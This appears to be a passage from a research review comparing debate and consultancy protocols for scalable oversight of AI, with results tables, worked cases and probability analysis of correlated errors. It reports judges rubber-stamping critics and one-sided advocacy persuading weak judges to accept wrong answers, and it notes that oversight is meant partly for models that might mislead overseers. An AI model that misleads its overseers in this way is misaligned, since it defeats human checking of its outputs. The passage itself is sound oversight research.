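| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61%, 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63%, 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 |
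| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

The first three leads are statistically significant, though the two for grids rest on about 120 puzzles each and could be as small as six points. The last two are not significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a true lead of about three points. These results differ markedly from those of February, when Elasky and Nakasako had used other forms of debate and found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

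Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pairing (122B and 35B), the judge wrongly accepted a solution on 16.0% of problems under consultancy and 8.7% under debate, while wrongful rejections stayed at about 3.5%. This is the right error to reduce for a developer who wants to use the verdicts as training rewards.

### What the critic gives the judge

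One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree of $n$ nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The proposer's program treated a total as too small only if it was below $n$, so it let some impossible totals through. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and a trivial case, wrote a table of checks and accepted the program. With a critic in the transcript, the judge worked through the lower bound, tried three nodes with a total of three, where the minimum is five, and rejected the program. The critic also made mistakes, such as passing the case of two nodes with a total of two in its opening, although the minimum there is three.

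Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate did not help, so this difference alone does not explain the critic's value. Elasky and colleagues propose two narrower conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

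The next table shows the evidence for both. The critic's scores are calculated from the researchers' counts of its correct and incorrect stances. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts where the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving a puzzle's rule.

| Pairing | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge, solution alone | Judge, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
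|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, grids | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, grids | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

The first condition fits the results well. In the three successful pairings, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge alone, and the judge in debate came within about three points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

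The case for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions hold in the three successful pairings and both fail in the other two, so the five pairings cannot show whether checking matters on its own. Checking dropped sharply with gpt-oss, and the researchers describe a case in which this did harm. The critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n = 0$, but the judge invented a special rule for that input, claimed the program contained it and dismissed the objection. But the gpt-oss critic was six points worse than the judge alone, so a judge that simply adopted the critic's stance would have scored lower. Failure to check the critic therefore cannot be the main reason that debate produced no gain there.

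The checking rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus labeled which transcripts showed checking, and one of the judges it assessed was a Claude Opus model. No one has compared its labels with human ones. The gap between 82% and 31% is large enough to remain despite considerable labeling error, but the near-perfect rates are less reliable.

Later results suggest that even the successful judges relied on the critic more than "checking" implies. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Still, the researchers concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution independently.

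If so, the overseer is about as accurate as the critic, and could do about as well by asking the critic for a verdict. That works as long as the critic is trying to be accurate. These critics had no reason to mislead anyone, but scalable oversight is partly meant for models that might mislead their overseers.

### The first reply and its cost

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score under opening-only debate, which stops at the critic's first stance, was statistically indistinguishable from its score under full debate. The judge reached the same verdict under both protocols on 94% to 99% of problems.

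This resembles the finding by Arnesen and colleagues that one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones, but it means something different. In their one-turn debates, neither speaker had read the other's work. Here the critic had read the solution before writing, so the opening was already a reply, and later rounds added only replies to that reply. Two independent consultants never reply to each other, so the finding that later rebuttals are useless doesn't show that nothing is lost by keeping the consultants apart.

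Further replies may help in other conditions. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. During training, that judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest when the proposer could answer the critic. Preliminary runs with their standard judge showed no such benefit. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict more often after reading rebuttals. The rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the score did not improve. These experiments involved no training, so they did not test whether debaters could learn to write more useful rebuttals.

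Opening-only debate also used few tokens. The figures below are the researchers' estimates of how many tokens each protocol used per problem, excluding the initial solution, for the pairings in which debate helped.

| Pairing | Single consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, grids | 0.615 with 89,600 tokens | 0.761 with 57,200 | 0.773 with 107,900 |
| Gemini, grids | 0.766 with 59,100 | 0.896 with 43,400 | 0.906 with 89,900 |
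| Larger Qwen, code | 0.692 with 38,000 | 0.846 with 30,600 | 0.833 with 60,300 |

A judge who read one critique therefore did 13 to 15 points better than a judge who heard a full consultancy, and the whole process used 19% to 36% fewer tokens. The programming figures are estimates from saved transcripts, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order. This is strong evidence, for both the grid puzzles and the programming problems, that the amount of computation does not explain debate's lead. It leaves open whether a second run of the model would help the judge as much if it produced another solution instead of a critique.

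### What one-sided argument does to a judge

The effect of one consultant's arguments gives some idea of what a second would add. On the grid puzzles, hearing the consultant defend a solution helped the judge a little, cutting its error rate by five percentage points with Gemini and nearly seven with Opus compared with seeing only the solution. These judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves, and an explanation of the rule helped them recognise a correct solution. Opus 4.5 rejected correct solutions to 21.0% of the puzzles when it saw only the solution, and to 2.5% after hearing the defence.

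But explanations of wrong rules were convincing too. With the proposer's explanation, the share of puzzles on which Opus 4.5 accepted a wrong solution rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Under debate it was 18.5%, and wrongful rejections remained rare, so the critic removed most of the explanation's harm and kept its benefit.

In mathematics, the judge did worse with one-sided argument than with no argument. The June update by Elasky and colleagues added olympiad problems, between 721 and 745 for each of three pairings, and the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right.

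| Pairing | Solution alone | Single consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in every pairing. The researchers read transcripts and concluded that the less capable judges were much more likely to agree with wrong answers after a full consultancy. This supports their view that extra advocacy can make a judge worse and gives some reason to doubt that a second advocate would help.

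Comparing debate with a single consultant makes debate look better than it was. Debate led single consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen models and 6.4 with gpt-oss, and the researchers count both as successes. But with gpt-oss, full debate did no better than showing the judge only the solution, so the lead came from the consultant making the judge perform worse. In plain accuracy, debate led consultancy by 2.5 percentage points with the larger Qwen pairing and 5.0 with gpt-oss.

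Marking mathematics on the final answer creates a further problem, which Elasky and colleagues had raised themselves in May. In pilot debates, models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems that the researchers had collected to rule out memorised answers. A critic who correctly exposes such a step gives the judge a reason to reject a correct answer. The mathematics results are therefore a poorer test of criticism than the programming results, where the critic and the hidden tests check the same thing.

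### Adding the second consultant

The researchers tested double consultancy with own answers, in which the judge rules on each consultant's solution, on the two Qwen programming pairings.

With the larger pairing, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two, over 973 problems. The reported gain of 2.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +5.6 ($p = 0.24$), so the second consultant may have had no effect. With the smaller pairing, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 with one consultant to 0.638 with two, over 952 problems, a significant drop of 5.6 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to −2.2, $p = 0.003$). Accuracy changed less, rising 0.4 percentage points with the larger models ($p = 0.81$) and falling 2.4 with the smaller ones ($p = 0.087$).

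The poor performance is probably not due to too little computation. At the rate given above, two consultancies with the larger models would use about 76,000 tokens, plus the tokens needed to write a second solution, compared with 60,300 for a debate.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by what the second speaker contributes. A second consultant adds more of the "one-sided advocacy" that the first offers, whereas a critic adds a verification signal, meaning a statement about the solution whose likelihood depends on whether the solution is right.

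This signal was strong on the larger Qwen pairing, where the critic agreed with 95% of correct solutions but only 27% of wrong ones. About 74% of the proposer's solutions were correct overall, compared with 91% of those the critic agreed with and 15% of those it disputed. A consultant defends every solution it writes, so knowing that it defends a solution leaves the chance that the solution is correct at 74%.

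This explanation accounts convincingly for the speaker's stance but less completely for the speeches. A defence can still be informative if defences of wrong solutions tend to be worse, and results on the grid puzzles suggest that consultants' explanations had some value. A second consultant also supplies a second solution, and the judge may learn something from whether it matches or contradicts the first. But the second consultant never examines the first one's program to look for an input that breaks it.

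The consultants here chose their own answers, which affects whether a second one provides a check. With two opposed answers, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, evidence for one counts against the other. In a programming contest, a second consultant may present a different program that is also correct, and defending it gives no evidence against the first. Both studies' findings about their own controls can therefore be correct. When there are only two answers, a case for the other one may be enough, but judging a single long solution may require someone to read it.

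### How much weight the result can bear

Only the larger Qwen pairing tests whether a second consultant can replace a critic. In that pairing, debate scored 14.0 points higher than single consultancy, and adding a second consultant gained 2.1 points, or 15% of the gap. If the gap is treated as exact, the uncertainty in the second consultant's gain puts this share between −11% and 40%. Dividing the largest gain consistent with the data by the smallest gap still gives only about half. In the reading-comprehension experiment, however, double consultancy closed seven points of a nine-point gap.

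The researchers did not report a direct test of debate against two consultants. The two differences imply that debate would lead by about 12 points, with a rough interval of 7 to 17 if their errors are independent. This is only an approximation, because the sets of problems differed slightly and double consultancy produced two verdicts per problem instead of one. But the implied lead is large enough that a direct test would probably have favoured debate.

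It is less certain how well this would hold with another baseline. A simpler judge prompt cut debate's lead with these models to 7.3 points, mainly by improving single consultancy. The researchers did not report testing two consultants with that prompt, but if a second consultant still added 2.1 points, it would close 29% of the smaller gap.

Debate had no lead over one consultant in the smaller Qwen pairing, so we can learn little from it about whether a second consultant closes a gap. It does show that a second consultant can make a weak judge perform worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Single consultancy scored 0.694 in this comparison but 0.741 in the June update, which used the same pairing on a slightly larger set of problems. The difference may be because the double-consultancy comparison used only one family of prompts. Whatever the cause, the difference is almost as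 large as the effect of adding the second consultant.

The researchers also do not explicitly say whether the judge saw both transcripts together when ruling on each solution, though their description of giving it a second transcript suggests that it did. If the judge had read each one separately, the experiment would have been the same as running single consultancy twice, and the score should have barely changed. The significant drop with the smaller models therefore suggests a joint reading, unless something else differed between the runs. A joint reading could also explain the drop, since a judge as small as Qwen3-4B may have trouble keeping two programs and two sets of arguments apart.

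The 15% figure may not apply to the grid puzzles, for which no double-consultancy results exist. A second consultant might help more there, because each puzzle has only one correct grid, whereas correct programs can look completely different. A judge who could not solve the puzzle could still easily see whether the consultants agreed.

The researchers describe the double-consultancy runs as preliminary and left a full version, including the grid puzzles, for later work. Their June update extended the other four protocols to eight pairings but did not add this one. Yet in the main text of their May paper, they state more firmly that debate's lead does not come from extra computation, at least on programming problems. Their token counts support that claim better than the double-consultancy runs do, because opening-only debate outperformed a single consultancy with fewer tokens on both kinds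 of task.

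## The case that two consultants can do better than debate

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than two consultants. They tested a different kind of debate from the one they used in May, when they reported that a critic helps a judge more than a second consultant does. The February experiments used ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the grid puzzles used in May, and BigCodeBench+, their repaired version of a popular set of Python programming problems. GPT-5-nano judged arguments from the larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments from Qwen3-8B.

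In both their two-proposer debate and the matching double consultancy, two speakers each defended their own solution, and the judge ruled on both solutions and could accept both or reject both. The only difference was that the debaters could read each other's work. The researchers ran each combination of task and models twice, once with ordinary speeches and once with the best of four drafts, for eight comparisons in total. Debate was significantly less accurate than double consultancy in six comparisons and showed no clear difference in the other two.

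Proposer-critic debate also lost to single consultancy in five of the same eight settings, tied in two and won in one. Overall, debate lost 11 of the 16 comparisons.

### Why the judge accepted failed programs

The largest effect appeared when the GPT-5 models worked on programming problems. A judge who saw only the two programs accepted 30% of those that failed the tests. The judge accepted 39% of them with two consultants and 90% with a debate. Most of the errors came in rounds where both programs failed. In those rounds the judge was right 62% of the time with two consultants and 11% with a debate. The corresponding error rates, 38% and 89%, nearly match the false-positive rates above, so the two sets of figures probably reflect the same mistakes and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

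Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, while a judge who reads two separate defences stays more sceptical. This is plausible, but it may not fully explain a false-positive rate of 90%. If each program counts separately, a judge who always accepted exactly one of two failed programs would have a rate of 50%. To reach 90%, the judge would usually have to accept both, which fits better with their preliminary finding that judges tended to declare both speakers correct.

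The rules of the debate may have encouraged this. The judge scored each debater only on its own answer, which is why Elasky and colleagues later dropped the format. Because the judge could accept both programs, a debater gained nothing by finding a bug in the other's. If the debaters mostly didn't criticise each other's programs, the judge would have read two defences that seemed to have passed a review.

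Double consultancy did better mostly because the consultants' speeches rarely changed the judge's verdict. Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, they changed 4.6% of verdicts, while the debaters' speeches changed 21%. Of the changes debate caused, 76% were for the worse, so it worsened about one verdict in six. On both tasks, the judge did as well or better without any speeches in nearly every condition. Any gain over the judge solving the problems unaided came from seeing a stronger model's solutions. The February results are therefore good evidence that this kind of debate can make verdicts worse, but little evidence that a second consultant's arguments improve them.

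### Faulty tests

In an appendix to their May paper, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on the benchmark. They had reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench and flagged 646. The most common problem, which they counted 552 times, was an ambiguous specification. They also counted 358 broken tests and 243 tests weak enough to pass a trivial program.

One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted both, but both failed the test. The round was scored as one in which both debaters were wrong and the judge was fooled twice, although the judge was arguably right. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

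Such tests would explain why the judge's errors were concentrated in rounds where both programs failed, since a broken test fails every valid program. They don't explain as clearly why debate would suffer more than consultancy, because both protocols used the same tests. Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic in a debate can truthfully say that a program will fail a mistaken test. But that objection would lead the judge to reject the program, which the scoring would count as correct, so it should lower the false-positive rate. Two-proposer debate also has no designated critic.

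A better version of the argument is that debate persuaded the judge to accept programs that met the specification and failed only because of a bad test. For this to explain the whole rise from 39% to 90%, at least 51% of the failed programs would have to meet the specification.

Whether that is realistic depends on which version of the benchmark the researchers used, and their two accounts differ. The May appendix names the original BigCodeBench, where the team's first check had found broken tests in 171 tasks (15%). At least one program failed in 18% of the GPT-5 rounds, so broken tests could account for most of the failures. The February report names BigCodeBench+, in which the team had already tried to repair those 171 tasks and another 208 with ambiguous specifications. Many faults may still have remained, because the later review flagged at least 267 tasks that the first check had not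 counted.

The review started with a language model reading debate transcripts alongside the specification and the tests. Debaters who can persuade a judge to accept a bad program might also persuade a reviewer to blame a good test. The team guarded against this by running every proposed test on the benchmark's reference solution. The review also independently found nine of a sample of ten bugs that users had reported publicly. It is therefore reasonable to believe that many of the tests were bad. It is still unknown how much of debate's 90% the bad tests explain, because the researchers did not report rerunning two-proposer debate on the cleaned tasks.

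Faulty programming tests also cannot explain all of debate's losses in February. Only four of the eight two-proposer comparisons used programming problems, so at least two of debate's six losses were on grid puzzles, where an answer is correct only if it matches the hidden grid. Both losses could come from one pair of models, since the researchers counted ordinary and best-of-four speeches separately, but they show that debate's poor results were not confined to one flawed benchmark.

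### The best of four speeches

Choosing among several drafts takes little compute and can approximate what training might do to speakers. When Elasky and Nakasako kept the highest-scoring of four drafts on the grid puzzles, without changing the solutions, the judge's accuracy under debate rose by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points with the GPT-5 models and by 0.4 to 6.8 points with the Qwen models. Under consultancy, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 0.4.

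The best result came from proposer-critic debate with the GPT-5 models.

| Speeches, grid puzzles | Single consultancy | Proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Best of four | 75.0% | 80.1% |

Debate went from 5.4 points behind consultancy to 5.1 ahead, and 3.0 points of that 10.5-point swing came from consultancy getting worse. The judge also accepted fewer wrong grids under debate, with the false-positive rate falling by 14.7 points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that debate speeches vary more in quality than consultants' speeches, so picking the best one matters more. The swing was similar with the Qwen models, at 8.8 points, but on programming problems selection favoured consultancy by about two points with both pairs of models.

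All four of these significant differences involved a critic and a single consultant. Selection did not significantly change the comparison between two debaters and two consultants on either task. One would expect this if the two-proposer format gives debaters no reason to criticise each other, because the best of four speeches defending the speaker's own solution still only defends that solution. If better speeches can improve debate's results against consultancy, it would therefore be in the proposer-critic version, which Elasky and Nakasako compared only with one consultant.

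### Two models that disagree

Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two debaters disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could see the whole question but answered only 19.6% of these questions correctly by themselves. The models in each pair came from different developers and, as the researchers noted, had different patterns of error. This is one reason to treat the result separately from experiments with two copies of one model.

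The questions came from three collections of expert-level multiple-choice questions: GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, which spans 285 graduate disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three for current models. The table averages the results over both pairs of models and both judges. Its last column shows how often a judge would be right if it always followed the model in the pair that was more accurate on that collection.

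| Questions | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 62.9% |
| SuperGPQA | 59.5% | 52.1% | 65.6% | 68.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 55.3% | 38.2% | 49.4% | 62.4% |
| All | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Double consultancy did better than debate in 8 of 12 conditions, usually by more than nine points, and none of debate's four leads was larger than three points. Disagreement resolution, the researchers' own protocol, in which the models may change their answers, did better than double consultancy in 9 of the 12. Jiang and colleagues write in their discussion that the interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy, with an exception for one pair of models on Humanity's Last Exam, but this is true only of disagreement resolution and not of debate.

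Much of double consultancy's overall lead of 7.8 points comes from Humanity's Last Exam. If every question counts equally, the lead is about 6.4 points, and without those questions it shrinks to about 2.5, which could easily be chance with some 450 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate scored 38%, worse than flipping a coin between the two contested answers. Either the debates led the judges towards the wrong answer, or the judges sometimes chose an answer that neither debater had defended. The researchers suggest that on very complex questions, several turns of interaction may be too much for the judge to follow. But double consultancy also had five turns from each model, so length alone can't be the reason. In a debate, the judge also had to follow the models' claims about each other's claims.

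The two protocols differed in more than whether the advocates replied to each other. In the sample transcript, the consultants used separate later turns to strengthen weak points, answer a sceptical judge, fill a remaining gap and finally explain the case simply, while the debaters spent the same turns arguing with each other. A simple explanation at the end may be especially useful to a weak judge, and a debater could have given one too. The researchers also told the double-consultancy judge to check whether definitions and units were consistent and to prefer derivations from first principles, but gave the debate judge more general criteria. Some of double consultancy's lead could come from these instructions.

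### When a reply helps

The sample question Jiang and colleagues picked at random shows what a reply can add. It asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because $(3 + 3/7) \times 7 = 24$. GPT-4o chose 6, on the grounds that $3 + 3 = 6$ was a useful step, but its only route to 24 was $3 \times 7 + 3$, which leaves out a 7.

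Under double consultancy, Claude laid out its solution five times and GPT-4o repeated that 6 was important. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, hesitantly picked Claude's answer, calling the validity of intermediate results "debatable" and giving GPT-4o some credit for finding 6. In the debate, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the four numbers. The judge repeated this objection in its verdict and decided firmly for 3/7. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had this kind of targeted refutation in mind, and a consultant could not have made it without seeing GPT-4o's sum.

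The average results suggest that such replies are uncommon, or that an equally confident reply from the wrong side often cancels them out. In this example, GPT-4o, defending the wrong answer, argued in several turns that fractions made the solution needlessly complicated. A judge who could not do the arithmetic might have found that persuasive.

### Letting the models change their minds

In disagreement resolution, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning at every turn, lists every point where they conflict and states which side has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The process stops when the models agree or after five turns, and the judge reads their final positions. On the number puzzle, the models convinced each other in the first turn and swapped answers, then swapped back in the second. In the third, Claude noticed the missing 7,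 while GPT-4o switched to 3/7 as well.

The models agreed in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore has almost no part in the result. If $P_R$ is the probability that the models agree on the right answer, $P_D$ the probability that they still disagree at the end and $q$ the probability that the judge then picks the right one, the final accuracy is roughly

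$$P_R + q P_D.$$

With $P_D$ at 4% or less, even a perfect judge could add only a few points. In debate and in double consultancy, the models never change their answers, so $P_D$ is 100% and the result depends entirely on $q$. Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that a judge with no ability would have a $q$ of one half. The debate results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that a weak judge can do worse than that.

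Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by 5.1 points overall, so letting models read each other's work can help. But in this protocol the replies help the models correct themselves instead of helping the judge decide between them. They can also lead a model that was right to give up its answer. GPT-4o and Claude scored 56.5% with disagreement resolution, below their 59.3% under double consultancy and the 64.4% Claude would have scored by keeping its original answers. The other pair scored 67.6%, slightly above its better member's 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues also state that the protocol assumes the models try to be accurate. A judge who accepts nearly every answer the models agree on offers no protection when that answer is false.

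Another doubt about double consultancy is that one model in each pair was right on nearly two thirds of the contested questions, as the last column of the earlier table shows. A judge who recognised the more capable model from its style and always sided with it would score 64.6% without evaluating any argument. Double consultancy scored lower, at 57.0%, so its result doesn't prove that the judges could tell good arguments from bad ones. To correct for this imbalance, the researchers used a smaller sample in which each model was right about half the time. On that sample, debate averaged about 42% and disagreement resolution about 59%. They did not report double consultancy's score on it, so double consultancy's lead over debate might depend partly on one consultant being better than the other.

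### A critic who may agree

In both studies, the judges were weak and could see the full question, and the speakers had no debate training and defended answers they had chosen themselves. Under these conditions, letting two advocates read each other's work can make a judge less accurate, so an overseer who has two proposed answers may do better to keep their advocates apart. The size of the effect is uncertain in both studies.

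Two consultants would not necessarily do better than a critic who is free to agree. Such a critic judges someone else's solution, and its verdict is informative because it could have reached the opposite one. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, each speaker had to defend its original answer to the end. A debater who had been persuaded couldn't say so, and its continued opposition gave the judge no information about who was right. In two-proposer debate, each speaker could acknowledge that the other's program was correct, but it had its own program to defend and no reward for checking the other's carefully.

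The February experiments included a critic who could agree, and the results were mostly poor. With ordinary speeches, the judge was 5.4 points less accurate on grid puzzles with GPT-5-mini's criticism than with a single consultant. Freedom to agree is evidently not enough if the critic is bad at finding faults or the judge is bad at using them. In May, with more capable models and harder problems, the same team's critics helped in three of five pairings. Elasky and Nakasako compared the critic with one consultant and the two debaters with two consultants. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues tested two consultants against a critic, so the case against debate in these studies applies only to rival advocates who read each other's speeches.

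## Whether the second speaker brings independent information

Published work disagrees first about what a judge can learn from a second speaker. Elasky and colleagues argue that a second consultant adds advocacy but no independent evidence about whether the answer is right. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, adding a second consultant provided most of the benefit of debate. A little probability theory makes both claims precise and shows which kinds of task each should hold for.

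### When a statement counts as evidence

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 0.74 probability of being right, which is about how often the larger Qwen model solved its programming problems. Someone then makes a statement $s$ about the answer. The value of the statement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would say it if the answer were right, divided by the probability that the speaker would say it if the answer were wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

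$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

In these terms, a verification signal is a statement whose ratio is not one. A consultant defends the answer whether it is right or wrong, so the defence has a ratio of exactly one and leaves the probability that the answer is right at 0.74. If a critic agrees with 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, agreement has a ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability to about 0.86. Disagreement has a ratio of one sixth and lowers it to about 0.32.

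The same rule applies to a consultant's defence. If consultants are vague about edge cases twice as often when their program is wrong, a vague defence lowers the probability that the program is correct from 0.74 to 0.59. So advocacy can inform a judge only if the judge can tell good defences from bad ones, which a weak judge may be unable to do.

All the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues gave verification signals, but the signals varied widely in strength. The strengths are ratios calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong stances.

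| Critic | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Objection divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, grids | 99% | 22% | 4.5 | about 60 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 95% | 27% | 3.5 | 15 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 84% | 37% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Opus, grids | 97% | 51% | 1.9 | 18 |
| gpt-oss, code | 96% | 53% | 1.8 | 11 |

The figure of 60 rests on a single mistaken objection, so it could easily be half or double that. But an objection was stronger evidence than agreement in every row. These critics rarely reported faults that weren't there but often missed real ones, so an endorsement from gpt-oss, for instance, is very weak evidence that there is no fault. The verdicts of the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen critics were also informative, but added little to what the judges would have worked out alone.

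Letting a speaker agree doesn't guarantee that its agreement is informative, either. In the disagreement resolution experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a model could switch to its partner's answer at every turn. Based on their breakdown of these choices, GPT-4o switched about 87% of the time when its own answer was wrong and 86% of the time when it was right. Its concessions therefore had a likelihood ratio of almost one, making them as uninformative as a consultant's support for its own side. Kimi K2 Thinking was more selective, switching 48% of the time when wrong and 27% when right.

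### Separate work and correlated errors

In these papers, two consultants are independent if neither sees the other's work. Statistical independence would mean that one consultant's failure does not change the probability that the other fails. Keeping the consultants apart does not achieve this, because two runs of one model have the same training and blind spots, and they face the same question, which may be hard.

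Let $p$ be each consultant's accuracy and $r$ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the consultants always succeed or fail together. Both are right with probability $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$, and exactly one is right with probability

$$2p(1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p = 0.737$, the probability that exactly one consultant is right is 0.39 at $r = 0$ but only 0.16 at $r = 0.6$. A judge can gain by preferring one consultant's answer to the other's only in those cases. The correlation also makes the second consultant least useful when the first is wrong. At $r = 0.6$, the second fails on 71% of the problems that the first gets wrong, compared with 26% if their errors were independent.

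Data from ordinary benchmarks suggest that $r$ is closer to 0.6 than to 0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models question by question. It found that the Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution fits the variation in a model's chance of solving different questions well. Wang does not apply this result to consultants, but the distribution's variance is $p(1-p)/2$, which makes the correlation between two separate runs of one model exactly one half. With $p = 0.737$, one consultant would then be right and the other wrong about 19% of the time. The correlation depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At low temperature, repeated runs resemble each other more, so $r$ is higher.

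Using models from different developers helps somewhat. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent opinions among $k$ models with average correlation $r$ is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r},$$

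which comes to about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. By the same formula, two consultants are worth 1.33 independent ones at $r = 0.5$ and 1.44 at $r = 0.39$. This is a modest argument for pairing different models, as Jiang and colleagues did, and it may weaken with time. In Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

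Programs show the same pattern at the level of individual inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, discarded those that failed three basic tests, and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. On average across problems, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and 72% did for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Pairs from the same model overlapped the most. A majority vote among three programs gained 43% of what it would have gained with independent failures, or 27% if one model had written all three. These figures concern inputs within a problem, so they are not values of $r$. But they fit the results of a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers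 write the same program separately. Those versions also failed together far too often to be independent.

### When a second answer is itself a check

The calculation so far concerns whether the consultants are right, which the judge can't see. The judge sees two answers, and whether they help depends on how easily the judge can compare them.

On a multiple-choice question or a grid puzzle, comparison is trivial: the answers match or they don't. If only one answer is right, two right consultants must match, while two wrong ones may not. Let $m$ be the probability that two wrong consultants give the same wrong answer. The probability that a shared answer is right is then

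$$\frac{p^2 + r\,p(1-p)}{p^2 + r\,p(1-p) + m\left[(1-p)^2 + r\,p(1-p)\right]}.$$

Measured values of $m$ vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed the same multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues found 60% on questions with three wrong options each, where random choice would give 33%. Wrong answers match by chance less often when there are more possible answers. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), two wrong specifications (logical statements of what a program must do) written directly in the same formal language meant the same thing about 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another.

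The next table puts these rates into the formula, with $p = 0.737$ and $r = 0.6$ throughout. It is only an illustration, since the rates come from other models and tasks.

| Wrong answers coincide | Same answer: it is right | Different answers: the first is right | Different answers: either is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
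| 10% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

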